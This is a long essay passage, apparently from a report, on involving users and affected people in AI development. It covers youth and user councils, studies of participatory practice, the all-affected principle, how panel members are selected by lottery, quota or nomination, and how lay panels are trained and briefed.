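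The argument for including neurodivergent people in particular is that they may lose more from badly designed restrictions. Some use AI companions, which are chatbots built for emotional company, to practise job interviews or rehearse difficult conversations. A council of clinicians asked to reduce risk might recommend limits that also prevent these uses. Weinberger also worries that the patience that makes a companion helpful can lead it to validate harmful ideas.

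The proposed councils would also red-team long conversations, in which a chatbot's safeguards can weaken. Teenagers who already exchange several hundred messages with a chatbot are well placed to test for this.

Weinberger also wants companies to invite public comments before large changes to features or safety policies, then publish a summary of the comments and explain what changed. This would create a modest duty to answer advice and give reasons for rejecting it. People outside the council could take part, although those who comment on a draft policy may not be those with the most at stake.

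Another proposal shows why a user council would still need engineers. Weinberger asks for end-to-end encryption, like that of the messaging app Signal, so that even the company couldn't read a conversation. Signal can do this because it only carries messages between people. When a chatbot runs on a company's servers, those servers have to process a message to answer it. Encryption that shut the company out completely would also make it hard to publish the figures Weinberger wants on how often safety filters fail in long chats. The demand for privacy is reasonable, but the council and the engineers would have to work out together how much of it they could meet.

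The youth-led group that Gold covered in October 2026 wants stronger laws, protection against digital fakes, and a focus on design that helps and protects people. A seat on a company's council is not among its four top goals. That makes sense for a group that wants stronger laws, since a company can give its advisers some influence over a product but can't pass legislation, and may lobby against it.

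The teen councils that signed the letter with ConnectSafely ask for a part in decisions about online safety. They also want better platform design, digital literacy education, and effective privacy and reporting protections, instead of a policy that relies only on restrictions. Adults who want to keep teenagers off a service and teenagers who want to use it safely may both call their position "youth safety", so a company that consults only one of these groups could easily mistake that group's view for a consensus.

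### How common participation is

Studies of how often developers involve outsiders cover published research, AI labs and commercial software teams. None samples AI systems at random, so they can't show what share of systems involved outsiders at all. They give better evidence on who takes part, at what stage and with how much influence.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, a 2023 study by Delgado and colleagues, covers 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. The researchers found the papers by searching the proceedings of computing and AI conferences, then classified each by its goals, what participants could decide, who took part and how. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, seven of them academics.

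All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for instance how the system explained its outputs. Only eight let them influence the model, such as the information it used or the threshold at which it classified a case. For someone claiming benefits, that threshold matters much more than the layout of the caseworker's screen, because it may determine whether an investigator contacts them. Eight projects also sought participants' input on the system's scope and purpose.

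Contact was usually brief. In 68 projects, researchers collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of these projects engaged with participants only once. One interviewee said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Three of the 80 projects kept community members involved throughout the design process.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI altogether, but a project that abandoned AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why developers abandon AI systems or never build them, notes that researchers are less likely to publish evidence about systems that don't materialise. Published work may therefore miss some of the cases in which participants had the most influence. In other respects it probably overstates participation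 across the field, since the researchers on these 80 projects had chosen to use participatory methods and most developers make no such commitment.

Between spring 2022 and the following winter, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs who had worked on public participation or its findings, and three outside experts on participation. Interviewees named 19 methods they had used or knew of, from surveys to cooperatives, but said their companies used such methods only occasionally and without consistent standards.

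The most common approach was a quick consultation, usually about an existing product or research decision. In several cases the people consulted were specialists in law, education or health, and none were members of the public. One practitioner described experts signing confidentiality agreements and handing over the intellectual property in their work.

Nine interviewees are too few to represent the industry, and several were reluctant to describe projects in detail, so the labs may have done more than the interviews revealed. But the interviewees were interested in participation, so they had reason to know about such work and to mention it. The interviews also took place before most of the labs' recent experiments with public input, so the study is better evidence about the obstacles to participation than about how often labs consult people now.

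Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what developers do with the reasons official guidance gives for involving people. They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil-society groups. Twenty-six of the organisations said participation should rebalance decision-making power, and 22 said it should help anticipate risks.

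The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Asking about one system was a sensible choice, because a general question would have invited people to describe good intentions. The answers show a large gap between the people a system affects and the people its developers involve:

| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected this group | Practitioners who involved this group |
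|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By comparison, 58 percent involved typical end users. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But 4 percent of 130 is only about five people, so the test for the general public could easily have missed a real difference. The gap in the table is better evidence, because even if every practitioner who involved affected non-users also said the system affected such people, about two-thirds of those who said so still left them out.

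The practitioners' motives differed from those in the guidance. Fifty-eight percent wanted to understand the needs of the people they consulted and 48 percent wanted to make the product easier to use, but only 11 percent wanted to give affected people some control. Their main methods were prototype and usability testing, each used by about 40 percent. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objective together with users or affected people. Nearly all said managers or a client had set the objective, and only three used outside opinions to check whether it was worth pursuing.

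Most respondents came from a commercial survey platform, and the sample was largely male and British. The survey probably overstates participation, because its advertised subject would have attracted people who already cared about it.

Newer research suggests that developers involve users more than they used to, but not much earlier in development. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, finds more studies since 2023 in which developers actively involve users. Contact is still mostly indirect, often through staff who research how people use the product, and it typically comes after the team has settled the core features. In healthcare, developers involve clinicians, medical ethicists and other professionals in judging whether a system is safe and clinically relevant.

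*Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects using public documents available up to early 2026. People can add projects to its open repository or dispute how an organisation describes its own projects. The repository is useful for finding precedents, but a longer list doesn't show that participation has become more common, because the number of AI systems has grown too.

### Why developers consult late or not at all

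The most obvious obstacles to participation are time and money. A practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute that product teams exist to "ship product", so anyone proposing a consultation is working against the team's incentives. Other practitioners were unsure whose job it was to organise participation. Policy or ethics staff may see the need for it, but engineers have to act on the results, and a team that had no part in planning a consultation has little reason to delay a launch because of it.

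Developers also need something to show people, because people give poorer answers to abstract questions. Designers interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* said that participants often couldn't discuss design choices until somebody had explained the consequences. General-purpose models make this harder because, as a practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute, they lack the specific intended use that a medical device has. These difficulties are good reasons to prepare people and use realistic examples, but not to wait until the objective is fixed. A benefits claimant, for example, doesn't need a prototype to say whether the benefits office should look for fraud or for people it has underpaid.

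Some developers think they already know what people will say. One practitioner at an AI lab would have spent more time on public engagement if the language model hadn't already needed serious work on its truthfulness. That is a reasonable priority, since developers don't need a panel to tell them that a chatbot should be truthful. But affected people could still help decide which errors to fix first, since a false statement about a benefits deadline matters more than one about a film.

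Some reasons for consulting people late are less respectable. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw possible conflicts between what participants might say and their organisation's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management's concern was the bad publicity. Late consultation suits a company with these conflicts because participants can still improve the product but are unlikely to challenge its purpose.

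Fear of criticism can also discourage companies from consulting people. Practitioners in the institute's study knew about participation-washing and worried about exploiting the communities they consulted, and some wondered whether it would be better to do nothing. A company that consults nobody avoids the accusation, but affected people gain nothing. Companies also tend to keep their experiments with participation private, partly for competitive reasons, so practitioners elsewhere can't learn from what went wrong.

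Several researchers interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* defended limited participation as better than none. Delgado and colleagues answer that it can be worse than none when it exploits participants or replaces a more serious process. Both views can be right. For example, a two-hour session with teenagers could fix a confusing crisis message, but it would do harm if the company used it as a reason to cancel a longer consultation.

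Elmqvist and colleagues think developers misjudge the costs of participation, because early involvement saves them from building unwanted features and redoing work. Wikinsert supports this, but it is one of a few cases chosen by people who favour participation. Early involvement also saves the developer work only if participants object to something that would have failed anyway. If claimants object to a fraud detector that the benefits office is happy to buy, the developer loses a sale by listening to them.

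Legal duties could change that calculation. Only 28 percent of the practitioners in the 2025 survey consulted people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory impact assessment at the start of development, in which companies would report how they had agreed the system's objective with affected communities. A company could still treat the assessment as a formality, but it would have to approach those communities before it had committed to a prototype.

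## How members are chosen

A benefits office that wants claimants to advise on a fraud detector must first decide which people the software affects and how to choose about a dozen of them. Both decisions affect the advice it gets. People the office already works with will raise different problems from people drawn by lot, and either group could leave out everyone the software has wrongly flagged for fraud.

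### Who counts as affected?

Under the all-affected principle from democratic theory, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he noticed some odd consequences. It seems to give people who pay more tax a greater say, because tax decisions affect them more. A Latin American friend had also told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in US elections.

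The principle is also hard to turn into a list of names, because the people a decision affects depend on which way it goes. Suppose the benefits office has money for one piece of software. A fraud detector would affect the claimants it flags, while a program that looks for underpayments would affect people who don't know the office owes them money. The office has to consult people before it chooses the software, when it doesn't yet know which group will be affected.

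*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) examines the philosopher Robert Goodin's proposed repair to the principle, which is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. A city office buying software for handling claims could spend the money on something else, and anyone with spare money or time has similar options, so the group of people who could be affected grows to include the whole world. Goodin accepts this. He thinks that ideally almost everyone alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made, and that in practice we should look for the nearest feasible arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that the principle can't identify that arrangement. If the whole world can't vote on the city's software, the principle gives no basis for deciding whether the next best group is the country, the city or the claimants.

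Inviting too many people is also a problem. In Lagerspetz's example, a thousand affected people vote alongside a million unaffected ones and lose control over the outcome. Many people who have never claimed welfare benefits have firm opinions about those who do, so the votes of the unaffected may not be random and cancel out, as Goodin expects.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, defends the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but as an ideal for comparing arrangements rather than an everyday procedure. As an ideal, it can show that a panel on welfare fraud is better with claimants than without them. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) is more sceptical, noting that job candidates are affected by hiring decisions but don't get a seat on the hiring committee. It suggests, more modestly, that decision makers should usually take affected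 people's interests into account. This is a reason for a developer to look into many people's interests, even if it can seat only a few people.

A developer still needs a way to choose among the people it finds. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes criteria that include how much a project could harm a person's interests, so it would include cancer patients when developers build tools to diagnose or treat them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a voting rule that would weight each person's vote in proportion to how strongly the decision affects her. Considering the degree of harm is more useful to a developer than asking only whether someone is affected, because it gives the developer a reason to choose a falsely accused claimant before a taxpayer who would save a few pence. If the developer estimates the harm itself, publishing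 a list of the groups it considered and left out would at least let those groups object.

### People who are seldom invited

Ajmani and colleagues want developers to consider secondary stakeholders, whom they define as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They interviewed 12 such people, three each of researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and sorted the interviewees' experiences into three types: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner.

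The definition is broad enough to include AI researchers and developers, who already get many invitations to discuss AI. Including data contributors is easier to justify. One interviewee, called Sabrina in the study, was a volunteer moderator on a platform, and developers use its content to train language models. She objected to this, but she could only stop contributing by leaving a community she cared about. Fiona, a paid content moderator, didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. Her employer had told her the job might be slightly challenging, but it involved watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country. Katie labelled images for pay until a batch of photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for.

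These people could tell a developer a lot about how it gets its data. But an ordinary call for volunteers would probably miss most people like them, because people have to know they are affected before they can reply. Sabrina said that most of her fellow moderators weren't thinking about AI training. Ajmani and colleagues advertised in researchers' chat groups, on advocacy mailing lists and in moderators' forums, so they were likely to hear from people who already knew they were affected.

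Organisations that hold records of the people affected can contact them directly. A benefits office can write to everyone its software has flagged, and a platform can message all its moderators. This doesn't reach people who aren't in the records, such as someone who never applied for a benefit because she had heard that the software flagged people like her.

### Three kinds of representation

A panel can represent people statistically, with a mix of members that resembles the population, as in an opinion poll. A member can also speak for an organised group that chose her and can replace her, or speak only for herself, drawing on lived experience.

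One person can rarely do all of this well. A resident drawn by lot to discuss a welfare system has probably never been investigated for fraud. An officer of a claimants' union may know hundreds of cases and be able to bargain, but may not have claimed benefits for ten years. A woman whose payments were stopped by mistake knows what that did to her household, but nobody has authorised her to speak for other claimants.

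In *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often ask community leaders to speak for a community. Parker and colleagues accept that these leaders have valuable insights, but argue that they can't fully represent the community's experience, wishes and needs. A leader can still do things that individual patients can't, such as commit an organisation to a campaign if a hospital ignores the advice.

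The roles also come with conflicting duties. A member drawn by lot is supposed to listen to the evidence and change her mind if it persuades her, but a union delegate who did the same might be breaking her instructions. If they vote together, nobody can easily tell whether a majority reflects what informed residents think or what the union had decided beforehand. A city that needs both views could survey residents, negotiate with the union and convene a separate panel of claimants, although a small city may not be able to afford all three.

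### The arithmetic of a 15-seat panel

Suppose a chatbot company draws 15 members purely at random from its users, and 2 percent of those users rely on a screen reader, which is software that reads a display aloud. Each seat has a 98 percent chance of going to someone who doesn't rely on one, so the chance that the group includes no screen reader users is 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 74 percent. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups, along with the number of seats needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one screen reader user.

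| Group's share of users | Chance that a random panel of 15 has no member from it | Seats needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 149 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 10% | 21% | 29 |
| 20% | 4% | 14 |

A single screen-reader user on the panel may not be enough, because the other members can easily treat her difficulties as peculiar to her. A random panel of 15 has less than a 4 percent chance of including two or more. If the company has ten separate groups of users, each as small as this one, it can expect only two or three of them to be represented on the panel.

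This is why organisers over-recruit, which means giving a small group a larger share of the seats than its share of the population. The company might reserve three of its 15 seats for screen-reader users, who would then make up 20 percent of the panel, ten times their share of users.

The drawback is that the panel's votes no longer reflect the user base. For example, the panel might consider a redesign that makes the chatbot quicker for most people but harder to use with a screen reader. If the 12 other members favour it by seven to five and all three screen-reader users oppose it, the panel rejects it by eight votes to seven. If the company instead weighted each group's votes by its share of users, 57 percent would be in favour.

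The company loses less than this suggests, because 15 people are too few to measure opinion accurately. Even a randomly chosen panel of that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 percentage points. The company should survey a few thousand users to find out how many would like the redesign, and use the panel to learn why some object and what changes would address their objections.

Over-recruitment matters more when the panel's vote is binding, because the extra seats then carry extra power. Angell and Huseby's weighting rule could justify that power for the redesign, which would take away screen-reader users' access and save everyone else a few seconds. The extra power would be harder to justify for a price change that affects everybody equally. Somebody also has to decide which groups get reserved seats, because at three seats each, five groups would fill a 15-seat panel.

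### Appointments, contacts and open calls

The simplest way to fill a panel is for the company to appoint its members. This is fast and works well for finding specific expertise, so it suits expert councils such as OpenAI's or the ethics board of Axon, which sells equipment to police forces. However, even a company that appoints critics decides which ones to hear. Appointment is less suitable for a panel like Amsterdam's, which included people on benefits, because a benefits office choosing among its own claimants is likely to prefer those who are polite to it.

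*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Most of them (22) went through organisations such as charities, universities and employers. Seventeen used advertising, social media or other public channels, which in some places included radio, bicycle shops and loudspeaker announcements. Ten used personal networks and six used events. Some projects combined several methods. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects, and participants started it in five.

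Twenty-four of the projects involved people who would use the system and 23 involved people who created its data, but only 14 involved people the system would make decisions about. In one case, the developers of a tool for healthcare workers left out the patients.

Kim and colleagues chose projects to show a variety of methods, so these counts don't measure how common each method is in general. For 20 of the 37 projects, the published record omits how researchers recruited at least one of the groups involved, which makes it hard for others to judge who was missing.

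The five researchers interviewed for the study all relied heavily on personal networks, and their accounts help to explain why. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits but failed to start a collaboration. Another warned that an unexpected offer of payment can look like "weird marketing research", but kept contacting strangers because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". A third had left out a whole group because including it could have added years to the project, and later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That seems right if the aim is to discover problems, since one patient can reveal a fault that no doctor noticed, but it would be wrong to report that patient's opinion as the view of patients in general.

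Kim and colleagues found their interviewees in a similar way, by contacting ten researchers they already knew of, and they acknowledge the bias this introduces. They didn't interview community groups, so the study can't show why the non-profits didn't reply.

If a community organisation nominates the members, it can reach people who would ignore a letter from a company, and it can support them if they disagree with the company. But it will tend to nominate people who are active in it and agree with its leaders. A local advice centre, for example, is unlikely to nominate a claimant who has never visited, or who went once and argued with the staff.

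In an open call, people volunteer and the organiser chooses among them. This favours people who hear about the call, have free evenings and think their opinion is worth giving. For the advisory panel described in Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the organisers invited applications from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, and picked six with different backgrounds and from different places. Their experience suited the panel's job of advising researchers on involving the public, and at one meeting the panel discussed which communities the researchers' proposed studies would miss. However, people who have enjoyed earlier consultations are less able to explain what keeps others away.

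### Elections and lotteries

Election is the only one of these methods that lets ordinary users remove a member who ignores them. It isn't among the recruitment channels that Kim and colleagues recorded, and it would be hard to organize for a large chatbot. Most voters would know nothing about the candidates, so the winners would probably be people with a large online following. Even under a proportional voting system, a group needs just over 6 percent of the votes to be sure of one of 15 seats, so the screen-reader users could all vote together and still not win a seat. If only users can vote, people who are affected by the system but don't use it have no say.

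Choosing members by lottery avoids campaigning, but the selection is only partly random. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that organisers invite a large random sample of people, and only some volunteer. A computer program then draws the panel from the volunteers to meet quotas, such as exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 college graduates on a panel of 100.

Organisers need the quotas because volunteers differ from everyone else. Suppose 150 of 200 volunteers are graduates, but the organisers want a panel of 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each graduate then has about a 13 percent chance of a seat, compared with 40 percent for each non-graduate. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that correcting a skewed pool makes equal chances mathematically impossible, so organisers can only try to keep them as close to equal as possible.

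The invitations can miss people too. Britain and the United States have no population register, so organisers there use postal lists. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), such lists under-represent rural, Hispanic and non-English-speaking households, among others. People who never receive a letter cannot be selected, even if there are quotas for their group.

Organisers also have to choose the right quotas. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) simulated panels of 40 and measured how well they matched a target mix of concern about climate change. With a plain random draw, about four of the 40 seats would have had to go to people with a different level of concern to match the target. Quotas on seven traits, including age, education and region, did not improve the match. Adding a quota on political alignment helped only slightly,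 but a quota on climate concern cut the mismatch by about 62 percent.

This is one set of simulations about one attitude, but it is a good reason not to assume that a panel with the right ages and regions will also have the right range of experience. A city choosing a panel on fraud detection should ask volunteers whether they have ever been investigated, and set a quota for those who say yes. Some people who have been investigated won't say so, especially if the city that investigated them is the one asking, so an independent organiser would probably get more honest answers.

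### Terms, conflicts of interest and dismissal

Rotating the members of a standing panel can give small groups a turn. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter and two more an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats and the next gets one, which leaves one seat for the two smallest groups. Over two successive panels, each of the small groups can have that seat once.

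Under the same rule, a group that makes up 2 percent of users gets a seat once the panels have had 50 seats in total. With 15 seats per panel, that happens by the fourth panel. Kalaycı and Micha note that permanent assemblies typically change their members every six months or every year, so the group could wait 18 months to three years for the fourth panel to start. That may be acceptable for a standing assembly like the one Belgium's German-speaking community set up in 2019, but it is long compared with how long a chatbot stays in use. A company would therefore do better to reserve seats for groups that a coming release could harm.

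When membership rotates, new members have to learn how the system works and what the previous panel asked for. Long terms let members build up that knowledge, but members may also grow fond of the company's staff and reluctant to embarrass them. Staggered terms are a reasonable compromise. If a third of the members leave each year, some of those who remain will always remember the company's earlier promises.

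Term rules also affect how freely members can speak. A company that decides whether to renew members' terms can remove a critic by letting her term run out. A single fixed term removes that threat. The safest way to handle dismissal during a term is to limit it to a short written list of grounds, such as harassment or repeated absence, and have the other members or an outside body decide. An organisation that nominated a member should be able to recall her, because she speaks for it. These rules don't protect a panel if the company can dissolve it, as Google did with its outside advisory council on AI in 2019, shortly after announcing it.

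Affected people are on the panel because they have an interest in the outcome, so conflict-of-interest rules need some care. A claimant who wants fewer false accusations shares that interest with other claimants, so it is no reason to exclude her, but having applied for a job with the software's supplier would be. She should also stay out of any discussion of her own case, because she has a personal stake in the result.

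Organisations can also have conflicts of interest. Some researchers told Kim and colleagues in interviews that their non-profit partners had gained funding from working with them. A small charity may be unable to take part without such money, but a charity that depends on a developer has a reason to nominate people who will agree with the developer. Requiring organisations to disclose this funding would help the rest of the panel judge their advice, and paying them from an independent fund instead would remove much of the problem.

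### Selecting teenagers

Choosing members under 18 is harder because a company will normally need their parents' permission. Even the study of secondary stakeholders, which set out to hear from neglected people, accepted only adults. Requiring permission excludes teenagers whose parents refuse and those who would never ask, such as a boy who talks to a chatbot about being gay because he can't tell his family. He is one of the people most affected by a parental alert. The company could recruit 18- and 19-year-olds who used the product recently and can give their own consent, although their memories of being 14 will be a little out of date.

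Permission is even harder to get for children in care. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to involve foster youth in designing the software that child-welfare agencies use to decide where children live. But the agency that uses the software may also be the child's legal guardian, which would let it decide who gets to criticize the software. It would be better to ask an independent advocate for the child for permission.

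Schools and youth groups are a convenient source of nominations for a youth council, but they tend to put forward confident, well-behaved pupils. Drawing names at random from everyone who volunteers would reduce that bias. The organiser also has to spread the seats across ages, because a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may use the same chatbot very differently. On a 15-seat council for ages 13 to 17, an even split gives three seats to each year of age. Terms have to be short because a member who joins at 16 becomes an adult within two years.

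To find the teenagers most at risk, a company can send the same invitation to a large number of teenagers and let those who volunteer describe their experience in confidence to someone outside the company. This is safer than searching their conversations for signs of self-harm or an eating disorder, which would be a serious breach of trust. A parent who saw an invitation based on such a search could also guess the reason for it.

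## How members are trained, informed and supported

A claimant who joins a panel on fraud-detection software knows what it is like to have a payment stopped, but she may not know how the software scores a claim or what else the benefits office could buy. She needs to know what the software does, what errors it makes, what the alternatives are and which decisions are still open, but she doesn't need to learn programming.

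The software's errors are probably the hardest part to explain. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones. It catches 160 fraudulent claims but also flags 490 honest ones, so about three out of four flagged claims are honest. A briefing that gave only the two percentages would make the software sound much better than that.

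The alternatives might include checking claims at random or hiring more caseworkers. If the office has already signed the contract, it should tell members at the start so they can spend their time on what they can still change, such as how many claims the software flags.

### Teaching people to question a product

The Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI is a group of residents who question businesses and researchers about planned AI products. According to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Greater Manchester People’s Panel for AI Terms of Reference* (2023), members first attend two training days, with about eight hours of teaching. They learn how a model finds patterns in data, how it can be biased and what the law requires. They also rehearse with a mock panel and practise "consequence scanning", in which they list a product's intended and unintended consequences and suggest ways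 to reduce the harmful ones.

A live session lasts two hours. The presenter pitches for 20 minutes and answers questions for 10. Members then withdraw for 25 minutes to discuss the product with an independent facilitator, so they can admit confusion without the presenter listening. Afterwards the chair reports back and the presenter responds. The timetable has no slot for an outside expert, so members depend heavily on the presenter for information about the product's faults. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Research summary* reports that panellists became more confident about questioning businesses and researchers, though this doesn't show that they asked better questions.

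Deliberative polls give participants more sources of information. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced reading, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts with competing views, and then survey them again. For a Meta-initiated forum on chatbots, participants received a 50-page information pack, according to Democracy Technologies. They met in groups of about 8 to 12 and voted on questions for a panel of six experts.

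Hearing from one supporter and one critic isn't enough to give members a balanced view. For the fraud detector, a panel might hear from an engineer who has tested it, a caseworker, a welfare lawyer and someone who would spend the money differently. Outsiders can also check the briefing materials. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, involving six companies, in which academics and non-profits vetted these materials. Some of them also served as expert speakers, so the vetting was not fully independent of the teaching.

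Trying a product helps members understand it, but they still need an explanation. In 2023 the European Commission convened 150 citizens to discuss virtual worlds and held one of their three sessions inside a virtual world. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) reports that a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse in the last working session. Claimants would learn more about a fraud detector by running invented claims through it and changing one detail at a time, such as the postcode, to see whether the score changes.

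### The Public Voices in AI panel

The People's Advisory Panel for Public Voices in AI, the British research project mentioned earlier, had six members and met six times on Zoom between July 2024 and February 2025. Members included a retired librarian who works in a café, a full-time carer and a technical manager at a water-heating company, according to Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), which panel members wrote. The panel mainly advised researchers, so it offers better evidence on preparing lay advisers than on teaching them to judge a particular product.

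In *Getting the best from a public advisory panel*, Anna Beckett, who convened the panel, writes that members' earlier experience of public engagement on AI gave them views to build on and the confidence to take part. They still needed time to get used to the job of advising researchers on what to ask other people, rather than giving their own opinions on AI. She recommends setting aside time for members to get to know each other, ideally in person.

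The meetings covered topics such as examples of AI use for a survey and resources for involving the public. At one meeting, members used AI-generated personas to explore which people in AI development need to hear from the public. At another, according to Connected by Data, government officials brought early design ideas for a new digital centre.

The organisers also made videos in which lifelike AI avatars explained the jobs in AI development. Members enjoyed the videos, though they were "a bit glitchy". Using avatars saved the organisers from finding six speakers at short notice and let them control exactly what each avatar said. That control would be a disadvantage in a briefing on a contested product, because members can't ask a recorded avatar an awkward question.

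Beckett warns against asking a panel how to engage the public, since its members aren't social researchers. They are better at saying where to find people they know, what would put those people off and who is missing from a sampling plan. Members felt they could have contributed more if they had helped design the project's strands of work. Beckett suggests including the convener in project management meetings, so that somebody notices when a decision is concrete enough to discuss and can still be influenced.

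The organisers had less success when they used AI to write up a session from an AI-generated transcript. The summary appeared to include some things the software had made up, and it strayed unnecessarily from the language used in the session. It was also only a page or two long, with too little detail to support its points. People who miss a meeting may know only what is in the summary. If a claimant says a letter made her feel like a criminal and the summary mentions "concerns about tone", an engineer could reasonably give the complaint low priority.

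Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but members should still approve a summary before anyone acts on it. Using AI to run the discussion could also affect who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI and expected its quality to be lower. The effect depended on their attitudes to AI, so a panel about AI that used AI to run its discussions could lose some of the sceptics it needs.

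Beckett reports that the panel led to tangible improvements in the programme. UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want* reports that panel members engaged most fully with a comic strip explaining AI. Both accounts come from people who worked on the project. Beckett recommends keeping a running "you said, we did" record to maintain members' trust, which would also make claims about improvements easier to check.

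### When the sponsor controls the briefing

A developer has to supply some of the training because it knows the most about its product, but it can mislead a panel by choosing which true statements to include.

The virtual worlds panel shows how a sponsor can do this. The Commission asked citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left little room to ask whether such worlds were worth developing. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film by the company without offering a critical view. Experts answered members' early questions only after work on the recommendations had begun, and an improv theatre troupe gave comic answers alongside the experts.

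More than a quarter of the panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel served to build support for existing policy. They attended every session, so their account of the briefing is good evidence of what members heard. But no second panel received a different briefing, and some of these citizens might have favoured investment anyway.

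Companies may also find it hard to be frank about errors. Partnership on AI notes that compliance staff may be limited in what they can tell participants, including anything that might suggest the company is liable for harm. One remedy is to give the panel a small budget to hire an expert of its choice, who reads the developer's briefing before the members do.

### How much information changes people's minds

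Learning about AI often makes people more favourable to it. For *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) ran a deliberative poll in Norway, with a control group, on using AI to place refugees, help welfare recipients into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that the views of chatbot users and non-users in Meta's forum generally moved closer together.

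Greater support after preparation could mean that people had lost unfounded fears, or that they had heard too little about the risks. Preparation can also make people more critical. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants became more opposed to facial recognition by an average of 0.34 points on a seven-point scale.

That experiment also compared ways of preparing people before a group discussion:

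| Preparation | Average change of opinion before the discussion, in points |
|---|---|
| Reflection guided by AI | 0.42 |
| Static material | 0.30 |
| Control group | 0.24 |

Beyond the change in the control group, AI-guided reflection added about 0.18 points and the static material about 0.06. The control group, which had no special preparation, then moved another 0.70 points during the discussion. For these people, talking to other members mattered more than anything beforehand, which is a good reason to care about who facilitates and whether one confident person does most of the talking.

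Groups that had used the AI guide also converged the most. They may have understood each other better, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the AI may have steered them all the same way. In *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 people discussed policies with AI models, and their opinions shifted in ways that resembled the results of real deliberative polls. This is mildly reassuring about AI tutors if the polls' own materials were balanced.

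Most deliberative polls test the combined effect of reading, experts and discussion. For example, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants across the United States with a control group of 273. Such a comparison can show that the event changed opinions, but not whether the briefing or the facilitator changed them.

None of these studies measured whether training makes people better at finding faults in an AI product, which is what a developer most needs to know. Researchers could test this fairly simply by randomly giving claimants either two days of training or a one-page briefing, showing both groups software with known faults, and counting how many each group found. They could test facilitation in the same way, by giving similar groups the same briefing but different facilitators.

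### Secrets and neighbours

A developer may refuse to show people an unreleased product unless they sign a confidentiality agreement. The Manchester terms allow presenters to ask for one. Members who sign see more, but they may be unable to discuss it with the people whose experience they are supposed to represent.

Beckett writes that members of the Public Voices in AI panel could bring in views from family, friends, co-workers and customers. A strict confidentiality agreement would prevent this. A claimant couldn't ask her neighbours whether a draft letter made sense to them. A union delegate would be worse off, because she couldn't tell the people she represents what she had agreed to on their behalf.

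A narrower agreement would avoid much of this. It could list the secret items, such as unreleased features and security flaws, and expire for most of them at launch. The company could also write a short outline of the questions the panel is considering, for members to share. If the company won't let a claimant ask her neighbours about a letter it will soon post to thousands of people, it is probably protecting itself from criticism.

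### The experienced amateur

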